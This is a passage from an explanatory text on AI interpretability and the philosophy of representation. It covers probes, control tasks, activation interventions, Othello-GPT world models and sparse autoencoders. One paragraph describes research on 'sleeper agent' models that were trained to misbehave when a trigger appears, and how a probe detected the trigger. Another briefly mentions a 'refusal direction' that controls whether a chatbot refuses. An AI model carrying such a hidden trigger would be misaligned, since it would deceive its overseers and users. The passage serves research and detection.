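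Budding calls this evidence preliminary and reports a serious problem with it. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well as edits in the place where Meng and colleagues had located the fact. A successful edit therefore shows that a change at that point can override the old answer, but not that the old answer came from there. Even so, the successful edits weaken the argument from the sixteen propositions. The model stores information in overlapping patterns of weights, yet an experimenter can change one fact with little effect on others, which is close to what Ramsey and colleagues meant by functional discreteness. This supports Egan's claim that discrete beliefs do not need discrete parts.

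It is doubtful that tacit knowledge amounts to belief. Budding notes that philosophers have distinguished the two because a person can use a belief in many kinds of situation, whereas tacit knowledge tends to serve one purpose, such as forming grammatical sentences. She uses the term "tacit knowledge" for its role in explaining behaviour and leaves stronger kinds of knowledge aside.

### Bayesian explanations and ordinary beliefs

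A network of Churchland's kind could reproduce the overshoot in the navigation example. Suppose engineers train one to estimate speed from noisy optic flow, using journeys in which slow speeds are as common as the slow-speed prior implies, and adjust its weights to minimise the squared error. The best estimate by that standard is the average true speed across all the occasions that produce a given measurement, which is the mean of the Bayesian posterior. With enough training and some signal of how noisy the flow is, the network will learn to multiply its measurements by about 0.8 when the flow is good and 0.5 when it is poor. Churchland's theory would also explain where the prior came from, which Orlandi complained Bayesian models fail to do.

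It would not replace the Bayesian explanation, though. The weights explain how the network arrives at 0.8, but only the two variances explain why 0.8 is the right figure. A distance between activation patterns is also not a probability, and a point might represent a single estimate or, as in a population code, a whole distribution. We therefore need a rule for reading credences from the geometry before we can use it to describe uncertainty. So state-space semantics is best understood as a proposal about the vehicles of credal states and about which credal states have similar content, and a Bayesian can accept it.

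An argument like the one about the sixteen propositions applies to Bayesian priors. If a prior is spread across all of a network's weights, it may not be separate enough for the network to combine it with new loss functions or new kinds of evidence. The transfer experiments tested people for roughly this ability. Transfer was partial in the coin-guessing task, which suggests that the priors people used there were partly separable. We would not expect this if priors were either strictly modular or not modular at all.

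If credal states exist, neuroscience should keep much of what Churchland expected it to discard. He listed perceptual illusions among the things that folk psychology cannot explain, and Bayesian models explain some of them in terms of credal states. These states are propositional in a broad sense, and they interact in ways that depend on their content. Decision theory adds cost functions, which play part of the role of desires.

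But they differ slightly from the beliefs of folk psychology. Churchland's example of a typical folk law is that someone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, will believe q, barring confusion or distraction. Suppose believing something means having a credence of at least 0.9 in it. A person can have a credence of 0.9 in p and 0.9 in "either p is false or q is true", which is the logician's reading of the conditional, but a credence of only 0.8 in q. She would then believe both premises but not the conclusion, without being confused. If the Bayesian theory is right, the law holds only roughly, and fails more often when an inference has many uncertain premises.

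The credences of perception are even further from ordinary beliefs. A traveller with a slow-speed prior may have no opinion about how common slow speeds are, and could not report the prior if asked. Telling her that she is about to overshoot may change where she stops without changing how fast she seems to be moving. Credences about where a coin has landed are much better candidates for beliefs, because a person can weigh them against rewards and sometimes put them into words. A successful Bayesian theory of vision would therefore show that the brain has states that can be right or wrong about the world, but it would not settle whether people have beliefs.

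## Reading a network's internal states with probes and testing whether they are used

Testing whether an internal state affects behaviour is easier in an artificial network than in a monkey's visual cortex. But scientists mean different things when they report that a network "represents" something, and these meanings call for different experiments. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort these meanings into three levels, according to whether a state carries information, holds it in a form the system could use, or affects what the system does.

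### Information, usability and use

At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about, in the sense of statistically depending on it. A heart rate represents excitement in this sense, and a tree ring represents rainfall. Nothing at Level 1 counts as an error. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a person puts on glasses that flip the incoming image and at first reaches to the wrong side of things. Her visual system still carries as much information about where things are as it did before, because flipping an image destroys no information.

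Level 2 adds that the information must be relevant to the system's goals, in a format that the rest of the system could use, or both. The signals that leave the retina carry the information that a cat is in view, but only elaborate processing can extract it. Later visual areas cannot have more information about the image than the retina sent them, but they have all or part of it in a more accessible form.

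Level 3 requires that the system use the state. When a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is drifting, many of its neurons may carry information about the movement of particular dots, but only some of them influence the decision. Neuroscientists count neurons in the brain area MT among those that do, because interfering with their activity changes the monkey's answers.

A measure of statistical dependence is enough for a claim at Level 1. A probe restricted to simple functions can support a claim at Level 2, and so can comparing distances between activation patterns, as Laakso and Cottrell did. Claims at Level 3 usually need an intervention, although changing the stimulus is sometimes enough. For example, frogs snap at cardboard cut-outs that share only the rough shape and movement of a worm, so they presumably aren't using information about a worm's other features.

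Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, because they suit different projects. But Level 3 matters most for the dispute between realists and instrumentalists, because a state that has no effect on behaviour cannot help explain it. Even Level 3 leaves out part of what a representation needs, because a state can have effects even if there is nothing it is supposed to be right about.

### How a probe works

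Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer of a language model carries the part of speech of each word. She runs the model on thousands of sentences, records the layer's activations h for each word, and pairs each record with the correct label. A linear probe then predicts the label by the formula

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Here W is a table of weights with one row for each possible label, b is a list of constants, and g turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the probe's errors and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on words left out of training. For a yes-or-no property, a single row of weights w is enough, and the probe amounts to a flat boundary through activation space at right angles to w.

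High accuracy shows that a simple function can recover the property from the activations, but not why. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, point out that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the property, as a word's frequency correlates with its part of speech. The information may also be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. Low accuracy is just as ambiguous, because the information may be present in a form the probe cannot recover.

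A more powerful probe, such as a small network with its own hidden layer, can raise low accuracy, but the improvement may come from the probe's own computation rather than from what the network represents. For example, a probe as large as a good vision model could identify horses from the pixels of a photograph alone, because the pixels contain all the information needed. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general point that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

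### Control tasks and untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and a set of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary a part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be labelled an adverb. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

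A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so it could memorise meaningless labels nearly as well as it could learn grammar. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. On a harder task, identifying which other word each word grammatically depends on, the large probe scored slightly higher on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%).

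Comparing layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. Linear probes were 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but the second layer's selectivity was 5.4 points higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's advantage in accuracy may arise because word identities are easier to read from it, which helps a probe that memorises.

That explanation reveals a weakness in selectivity as a measure. To do well on the control task, a probe must be able to memorise labels, but it also needs activations that distinguish one word from another. A high control score may therefore reflect the activations as much as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports such a case. Its proposed method, which prompts a language model for the labels, scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least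 selective method in the comparison, although other evidence had suggested the opposite.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it has the same label in every sentence. A probe that ignores context could therefore label every word it has seen before correctly in the control task, but not when labelling real parts of speech. Because the two tasks differ in more than whether their labels are random, the difference in accuracy between them is hard to interpret.

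In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov score a probe by the number of bits needed to send the labels with it, instead of by its accuracy. As an invented example, suppose someone has to send 1,000 yes-or-no labels to a colleague who already has the activations. Sending the labels directly takes 1,000 bits. If describing a probe takes 50 bits and correcting its errors takes another 100, the total is 150. If the labels were random, any probe that got them right would itself take about 1,000 bits to describe, so using it would save nothing. The measure therefore penalises a probe that learns the labels itself instead of reading them from the activations.

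Another check is to train the same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights, and measure how much better the probe does on the trained network. The comparison is needed because random weights scramble the input without necessarily destroying it, so a property that is easy to read from the input will often remain readable. This check is especially important for powerful probes because of a result by Sutter and colleagues (2025), which Barez and colleagues mention. If the function that maps activations to an interpretation can be complicated enough, it can match even a randomly initialised network to any causal model.

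### A bit that the network ignores

None of these checks reaches Level 3, as a tiny example shows. Suppose a network receives two bits, a and b, and has to output a. Its hidden layer has two units with activations

h₁ = a + b  and  h₂ = a − b

and its output is (h₁ + h₂)/2, which equals a. A linear probe that computes (h₁ − h₂)/2 gets b right every time, yet the output is the same whether b is 0 or 1. Looking at the units one at a time would not reveal this, because both of them vary with b and both affect the output.

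The probe has just two weights, so it can't succeed by memorising. An untrained version of the layer would almost always preserve both bits too. Checking this would show that b is readable because of the input, not training, but it would show the same for a, which the network does use.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe the general case, in which one part of a layer contains a model of the world but later layers read only the other part. They expect this to be a practical problem because, when a layer has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, some linear function of it is likely to match a simple fact about the world that the network never uses.

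### Erasing, patching and shifting

To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers change the activations and watch the output. One method erases the property. If w is the direction that a probe uses to read it, they subtract from each activation its component along w:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

In the example, w for the second bit, b, is (1, −1). When both bits are 1, the activation is (2, 0). Erasing b turns it into (1, 1), which still gives an output of 1. Erasing the first bit, a, for which w is (1, 1), turns (2, 0) into (1, −1), which gives an output of 0. Across all four inputs, erasing b changes no outputs and erasing a makes every output 0. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, cite a 2022 experiment in which Lasri and colleagues applied the same idea to grammar. Erasing the information about whether a noun is singular or plural impaired a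 language model's ability to choose the matching verb.

Patching copies part of an activation from one run of the network into another. If a researcher copies the component along (1, 1) from a run in which a is 1 into a run in which a is 0, the output changes from 0 to 1. Unlike erasure, which tests whether the network depends on the information, patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

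Researchers can also add a multiple of some direction to an activation, which they call steering. The direction may come from a probe, or from subtracting the average activation for one kind of input from the average for another. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction the second way, using requests that a chatbot refused and requests that it fulfilled. Changing activations along this direction strongly affected whether the chatbot refused.

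A network may use a property even if editing it leaves the output unchanged, because a second copy elsewhere might be enough. A changed output can also mislead, since an edit aimed at one property may disturb another. If a and b had been equal in every example the researcher used, a probe for b could have succeeded by detecting a, and erasing the direction it relied on would have damaged the output even if the network did not use b.

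An intervention can also mislead by putting the network in a state it never normally enters. Suppose the researcher notices that the first hidden unit varies with b and patches that unit alone. She runs the network with a = 0 and b = 1, where h₁ is 1, and copies this value into a run in which both bits are 0. The activation becomes (1, 0) and the output 0.5. Only b differed between the two runs, so she concludes that b affects the output. But her conclusion rests on an activation that no real input produces, since the network's inputs produce only (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 0).

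The danger is greater in a large network, where nobody can list the normal activations. Barez and colleagues warn that steering may alter several features at once or work through pathways that the network does not normally use for the behaviour. Shifting activations in a straight line is especially risky if the network arranges a property along a curve. If it encoded compass directions as points on a circle, a shift from north towards south would pass through the centre, which corresponds to no direction. Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) try to avoid such problems by steering along a curved surface fitted to the activations.

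For these reasons, a test that predicts exactly how the output should change is much more informative than one that looks for any change. Researchers can rarely make such predictions about ordinary language, but they can about board games.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves depend on the colours of the discs on the board, which can change many times in a game.

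In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network of the same type as a language model only to predict the next move in lists of Othello moves. They did not give it the rules or show it a board. The network had eight layers, with 512 activations at each position in the list, and a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square where a player can move. They trained one version on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

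The version trained on random games made an illegal move its top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the network had memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate in testing was still only 0.02%. The network had never seen those sequences, so it must have learned something more general than a list of games.

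They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of at best 20.4% on the network trained on random games, against 26.7% on the untrained network. Always answering "empty" would give an error rate of about 47%, so nearly half of the squares were occupied on average. A probe that identified every occupied square but assigned colours at random would be wrong on half of those, or about 23.5% of all squares. The linear probes did little better than that, and occupied squares are easy to identify because all but the central four appear in the list of moves.

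Probes with a hidden layer brought the error rate down to 1.7% in the seventh layer. On the untrained network, the error rate for the same kind of probe never fell below 25.4%. This comparison helps test whether the probe computed the board itself from traces of the moves. If it had, it should also have had some success with the untrained network, which preserves those traces too.

Next came the interventions. Li and colleagues chose a square and changed the network's activations until the probe reported a different colour for it. They used gradient descent, the method by which networks learn, but kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activation x:

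x′ = x − α × (gradient of the probe's error with respect to x)

Here the "error" is the difference between the probe's output and the altered board, and α sets the size of each step. They repeated the change in each later layer because those layers would otherwise take in information about the old board from earlier positions in the list.

Suppose a row begins with a black disc, then a white disc, then an empty square. Black can legally move to the empty square because this would trap the white disc. If the intervention turns the white disc black in the network's activations, and no other line makes the move legal, the network should stop predicting that move. The predictions did change to fit the altered boards. Before the interventions, they differed from the new set of legal moves by more than two squares on average, and afterwards by a small fraction of a square. This held even for boards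 that no legal game could produce. Gradient descent can easily find an activation that changes only the probe's answer, but that would not explain why the predicted moves followed the rules of the game.

### Black and white, mine and theirs

The failure of the linear probes depended on how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg relabelled the discs of the player about to move as "mine" and the opponent's as "theirs". With these labels, linear probes on the same network had error rates below 1% in the later layers. They could also change a disc's represented owner by shifting the activation along a single direction, without gradient descent through a nonlinear probe.

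Whether a linear probe works can depend on whether discs are labelled mine and theirs or black and white. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. A disc is black when m and t are equal, so the black cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the white cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs have the same midpoint, (0, 0). If a flat boundary separated the black cases from the white ones, that midpoint would have to be on both sides of it, which is impossible. So no linear probe can tell black from white using m and t alone, though a probe with a hidden layer can.

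The two descriptions are equivalent at Level 1, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other, but they are very different at Level 2. It makes sense for the network to use the second, since whether a move is legal depends on who owns the discs, not their colour. The first round of linear probing had tested the researchers' choice of categories as well as the network.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the result to seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, which they trained to predict Othello moves. They report accuracies of up to 99% in recovering the board by an unsupervised method, and close similarity between the board features that different models learned. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence than the earlier work. The findings make it less likely that the original result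 was an accident of one architecture, but readable boards and similar features are evidence at Level 2. The evidence that a network uses its board still comes mainly from the interventions.

### One board or many local rules

Finding an accurate board representation inside a network does not show how the network computes it. According to work that Millière and Buckner discuss, Othello-GPT uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than the single short procedure for flipping discs that a programmer would write and apply everywhere. These heuristics are many separate local rules that sometimes conflict, but their combined output is usually right. One rule might mark a particular disc as "mine" whenever the opponent has not recently played near it.

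The result of the interventions still stands. A person can work out where she is from dozens of unreliable cues and still steer by a single estimate of her position. But the local rules limit what we can infer from the probe's accuracy, because rules that agree in ordinary games may disagree in unusual ones.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, devised tests of whether a model has learned the structure behind its data. They observe that a model can make legal predictions almost all the time without tracking the situation. In Connect Four, a column closes only when it is full, so a model that treats every column as open will predict legal moves for most of a game.

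Their tests compare sequences of moves. If two sequences lead to the same position, the same continuations should be legal after both, and the model should treat them alike. If they lead to different positions, some continuation, perhaps several moves long, should be legal after only one of them, and the model should distinguish them. These tests need no access to activations and can detect errors that a test of the next move alone would miss.

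The researchers applied these tests to networks trained on the turn-by-turn routes of taxi rides in New York. The networks nearly always proposed a legal turn and usually found valid routes between places. Yet the street map that best fitted their predictions contained streets that do not exist, and their performance fell sharply when the researchers forced them to take detours. For Othello, the network trained on random games did well on the tests, but the one trained on championship games did not. Random games contain many positions that no good player would reach, so a network trained on them may be less able to rely on rules that work only in familiar positions.

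In 2025, Vafa and other colleagues tested what a trained network carries over to a new task. They trained a network to predict the orbits of planets accurately, then gave it a small amount of further training to predict the forces on the planets. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, the forces it predicted should have followed Newton's law of gravitation. They did not, and the formula that best described them varied from one sample of solar systems to another. In a similar test with Othello, networks given a little further training to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one.

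These experiments resemble the coin-guessing test of transfer in people. A network that learned only to predict legal moves needs to distinguish two boards with the same legal moves only to the extent that those moves will differ later. Its internal state may therefore match the board well enough for that task but be much less useful for others. But further training changes a network, so poor results afterwards do not show that the original network lacked the information.

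### What counts as a world model

People who disagree about whether a network has a "world model" may just be using different definitions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg offer one that builds on probing. Let w be a state of the world, α(w) the data that it gives rise to, and f₁ the part of the network up to the layer under study. The layer contains a world model if there is a simple function g, such as a linear probe, for which

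g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world. For Othello, w is a game in progress, α(w) is the list of moves so far, and φ(w) says who owns each square. The equation need hold only approximately, since no network is perfect.

This would be too easy to satisfy without further conditions. They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could get the same description straight from the input. A model of which Othello squares are occupied fails this condition, because that can be read from the list of moves, but a model of who owns each square passes. The condition also casts doubt on a well-known result of Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), who found that a linear probe can read the locations of places from a language model's activations. Simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough map of this kind, so showing that the network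 had learned it would take more work.

A world model is "emergent" if no equally simple function could recover it from the network's output. A network trained to label the mood of a text will naturally contain information about mood, which makes finding it uninteresting. And a world model is "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on it. With f₂ for the rest of the network, z for the layer's activation and A for the relevant aspect of the output, the condition is

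A(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

for some function φ₂. In other words, someone who knew only what the probe reads from z could work out that aspect of the output. Their example is a network that Radford and colleagues (2017) trained to predict the next character in product reviews. A single unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and holding it at zero made the network write negative reviews. In the network with two bits, b fits the basic equation but is neither learned nor causal.

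The definition concerns only what is inside the network, while the 2024 tests concern only its behaviour. A program that looked up every possible sequence of moves in noughts and crosses would pass those tests perfectly, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it would be unhelpful to say it has a model of the game. Conversely, a network could satisfy their causal condition in ordinary play and still treat some equivalent positions differently. A claim that a network has a world model is therefore clearest when the writer specifies which standard they are using.

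Millière and Buckner define a world model as a representation of the environment that preserves its structure and on which the system's success depends. They think Othello-GPT meets this minimal definition, but they also describe stricter ones. One requires the world model to be coherent across the whole domain, and the local rules cast doubt on whether Othello-GPT's is. Another requires it to support planning, so that the system could try out future moves before choosing one, and they know of no evidence that Othello-GPT does this. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) treats this as a matter of degree. Its "fractured understanding" hypothesis is that networks often capture real regularities, but their competence is spread over fragments that are each reliable only locally.

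### Probing large language models

Large language models are harder to test, because ordinary text has no equivalent of the Othello board. Researchers have to decide which property to look for, and a probe may instead detect another property that correlates with it. Millière and Buckner describe how Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) examined probes that other researchers had trained to distinguish true statements from false ones. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. They had apparently learned to detect something that accompanied truth in the training examples, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

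A probe can be useful even if it detects only a substitute for the state of interest. Barez and colleagues discuss a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The experimenters took the difference between a model's activations when it answered yes and when it answered no to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. The direction given by this difference separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly. That is enough for an alarm, which requires only a reliable sign of trouble, whether or not the model uses that sign. But it would be poor evidence that the model had a state about danger.

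The problem of the overpowerful probe now also arises when some researchers train one language model to answer questions in plain English about another's activations. Such a model is far more expressive than any probe that Hewitt and Liang tested. It may reconstruct the original prompt from the activations and then work out a plausible answer from the prompt alone. Barez and colleagues report that studies in 2026 found this kind of failure to be severe and common.

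*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) combines probing with intervention more carefully. Language models often do better on a problem if they first write out their working (a chain of thought). The researchers patched activations from these chains into runs where the model answered directly, and trained probes to predict which patches would succeed. Patches from early in a chain succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could predict success well just by detecting an activation's position in the chain.

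To rule this out, they adapted Hewitt and Liang's method and shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of successes from failures. The real probes beat the shuffled controls by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and all 50 probes in the main analysis did better than their controls. Position alone therefore cannot explain their success. Each label records the result of an intervention, so the probes predict the effect of intervening with an activation, not just a property of the text. They do not identify what the activations that rescue an answer represent.

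## Finding features in a network without labels

A probe can find only the properties that someone thought to test. Linear probes did badly on Othello-GPT until researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" and "theirs", even though a board game offers few descriptions to choose from. Nobody has a list of the properties that a large language model might keep track of. Researchers have therefore developed methods that search the activations, without labels, for patterns that might each correspond to one property.

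The simplest method is to see which inputs make each individual unit respond. This often fails because a single unit responds to several unrelated things. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) calls this polysemanticity and describes it as a major challenge for the field.

### More properties than units

The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the idea that a network keeps track of more properties than it has units by giving each property a direction instead of a unit. Suppose a layer has two units and must record whether a text is in French, whether it mentions whales, and whether it contains computer code. It could use three directions spaced evenly around a circle:

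French (1, 0), whales (−0.5, 0.87), code (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can measure each property by taking the dot product of the activation with that property's direction and replacing negative results with zero. For a French text, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the layer gets 1 for French and 0 for the others. But the first unit varies with all three properties, so it is confusing to study alone.

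This arrangement breaks down when properties occur together. A French text about whales produces the sum of two directions, (0.5, 0.87), and each property registers at only half strength. If the text also contains code, the three directions cancel out and none of the properties registers. Superposition therefore works only if the properties rarely coincide. If each of the three occurs independently in 1% of texts, two or more will coincide in about 3 texts in 10,000. Interference is also weaker in larger layers. A layer of a thousand units can hold only a thousand perpendicular directions, but far more nearly perpendicular ones.

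If this is how networks work, every activation is the sum of a few directions from a much larger set. A researcher sees only the sums and has to recover the directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The most common tool for finding features without labels is the sparse autoencoder. It builds on decades of work on sparse coding, and Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers were using it on language models with billions of parameters.

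A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to copy the activations of the first. It has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the layer it copies. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths f:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

Here W₁ is a table of weights, b₁ is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the strengths:

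x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Each column of W₂ is a direction in activation space, so the rebuilt activation is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total strength, weighted by λ. Researchers typically fix the length of every column of W₂ at 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns to compensate.

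The penalty matters because many sets of directions can rebuild the same activations. In the example with two units, an autoencoder could rebuild all three activations perfectly with either the three original directions or four that point right, left, up and down. With the original directions, each activation requires a total strength of 1. With the other four, French still requires 1, but whales requires 0.5 of "left" and 0.87 of "up", a total of 1.37. Code requires the same total, with "down" in place of "up". The penalty therefore favours the directions that the network used.

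### Labels and steering

Training produces a long list of unlabelled directions. To label one, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly, and a person or another language model describes what those inputs have in common. If the top twenty texts all mention whales, the label will be "whales". But thousands of texts about ships might activate the same direction more weakly, so a good label should also predict which inputs activate it weakly or not at all.

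Steering also tests the label, by adding the direction to the network's activations and checking whether the output changes as the label suggests. If the label is "whales", for instance, a story about a bakery should start to mention whales. Adding a random direction of the same length gives a baseline, since any large enough change to the activations will change the output somehow.

A label describes what makes a feature respond in the autoencoder's encoder, whereas steering uses the feature's direction from the decoder, so the label may not match the effect of steering. For example, a feature labelled "insults" because it responds to insults in the input might make the network apologise when a researcher adds its decoder direction.

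### Two meanings of "feature"

Researchers use "feature" both for a direction that an autoencoder finds and for the property that the direction responds to. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's blog post, finds both uses in two of the field's best-known papers. Olah and colleagues (2020) write that weights connect features, so features must be inside the network, but they also mention "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of dogs. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly use the word for things in the input, such as the colour red, but also apply it to curve detectors. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define features as interpretable properties encoded in neurons and, a few sentences later, as directions in activation space.

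The post recommends distinguishing vehicle from content. The direction is the vehicle, and being about whales is the content that researchers attribute to it. It is clearer to use "feature" for the direction and "property" for the other sense.

Confusing the two makes some claims sound stronger than they are. Finding a direction that responds to whales doesn't show that part of the network has the function of tracking whales, because the network may never use that direction. Similarly, two networks that "share a feature" may respond to the same property through quite different directions.

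### Does the autoencoder discover features or impose them?

An autoencoder always produces a list of features, including when the network is not organised that way. Its loss has a Bayesian interpretation that shows what it assumes. For a fixed set of directions, the strengths with the lowest loss are those that maximise

exp(−‖x − x̂‖²) × exp(−λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ))

The first factor is a likelihood with Gaussian noise, and the second is a prior under which properties are usually absent or weak. Like the slow-speed prior, this prior shrinks estimates. If a single direction is present at strength 1 and λ is 0.2, the best estimate is 0.9. The prior is part of the researcher's method, not the network. Researchers can avoid the shrinkage by limiting how many features may be active instead of penalising their total strength, but that still assumes that few features are active.

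One way to test this assumption is to train several autoencoders on the same activations with different random seeds, which determine their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that runs with different seeds find different features, as one would expect if the activations had no natural division into separate directions. In the earlier example, a network encodes compass bearings as points on a circle. If all bearings are equally common, an autoencoder with twelve evenly spaced directions will do exactly as well when all twelve are rotated by ten degrees, so the seed determines which set it finds.

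Runs of an autoencoder can give different results even when the network has real features to find. If a network uses 10,000 directions and the autoencoder has room for 2,000, each run may recover a different part of the real set. Features that recur in many runs are better candidates for the network's own units, but recurrence is not proof, because a flaw that lowers the loss will also recur in every run.

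Feature absorption is one such flaw. Barez and colleagues list it among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders, along with instability across seeds. Suppose a network has one direction for animals and another, perpendicular to it, for whales, both of length 1. Texts about whales activate both, since whales are animals. An autoencoder that found these two directions would need a total strength of 2 for a text about whales. It can reduce that total by replacing the whale direction with one halfway between the two, which rebuilds the same activation at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The animal feature then does not activate on texts about whales. Its most active examples would still be texts about dogs and horses, so a researcher would label it "animals" and might not notice that it misses whales.

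A linear probe trained to detect animals would not have this problem, because the network's own animal direction gives the same reading for whales and dogs. More generally, a linear probe can use any direction, including the one an encoder uses to detect a feature. With enough representative labels, the best linear probe should therefore classify a known property at least as well as any single feature. Autoencoders might have an advantage when labels are scarce, or when the labelled examples contain a misleading cue, as they did for the probes meant to detect truth. But the main reason to use an autoencoder is to find properties that nobody thought to label.

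As with probing, the results can be compared with those from an untrained network. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on randomly initialised transformers. Some readable features can be expected even there, because random weights can preserve structure in the input. Suppose each input is a sum of a few directions, x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …, and an untrained layer multiplies it by a table of random weights R. The result is f₁Rv₁ + f₂Rv₂ + …, which has new directions but the same strengths. If one of those strengths tracked the word "whale" before the layer, it still does afterwards. Real layers are more complicated, but the example shows that a readable label may reflect structure in the text alone. A feature that responded to bugs in computer code would be better evidence of learning if the untrained network had no similar feature.

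Because of these problems, low reconstruction error and readable labels are weak evidence that a network uses the features, much as a good fit to behaviour is weak evidence for internal credal states. The features may still be real and useful. Newer methods try to tie features more closely to what the network does. Barez and colleagues cover transcoders, which learn to predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation. They also discuss training the network itself to have sparse features or sparse weights, which reduces the need to impose a sparse description afterwards but may reveal less about networks trained in the ordinary way.

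### Directions that lead to words

A reader of the philosopher's post suggested distinguishing features found by their local statistics from features found by their effect on the whole computation. Sparse autoencoders find the first kind. Researchers at Anthropic took the other approach with a technique called the Jacobian lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study several versions of the company's language model, Claude.

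The lens measures how a small change to an activation in a middle layer affects the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. With h for the activation in the middle layer, it computes

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

over positions in a thousand passages of text. The average picks out effects that a change tends to have across many contexts, rather than in one particular sentence. The model already has a table, W, that converts final activations into a score for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each row of WJ is then a direction in the middle layer for one token. Adding that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later.

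Each of these directions corresponds to a word, so no one has to interpret it afterwards. When Claude processed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

To test whether the model was using this state, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activation contained, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that, like this one, required an unstated intermediate step, similar swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on the smallest model, Haiku 4.5, and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

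The "spider" direction might have contained a trace of "eight", so that swapping it changed the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the directions for the answers themselves. Swaps of the intermediate step took effect in layers about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model computes the answer from "spider" rather than getting it directly from a trace of "eight" in that direction.

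They also tested whether a single direction could serve several purposes. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers, and they failed most often when the original direction was only weakly active.

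### A small part of the activation

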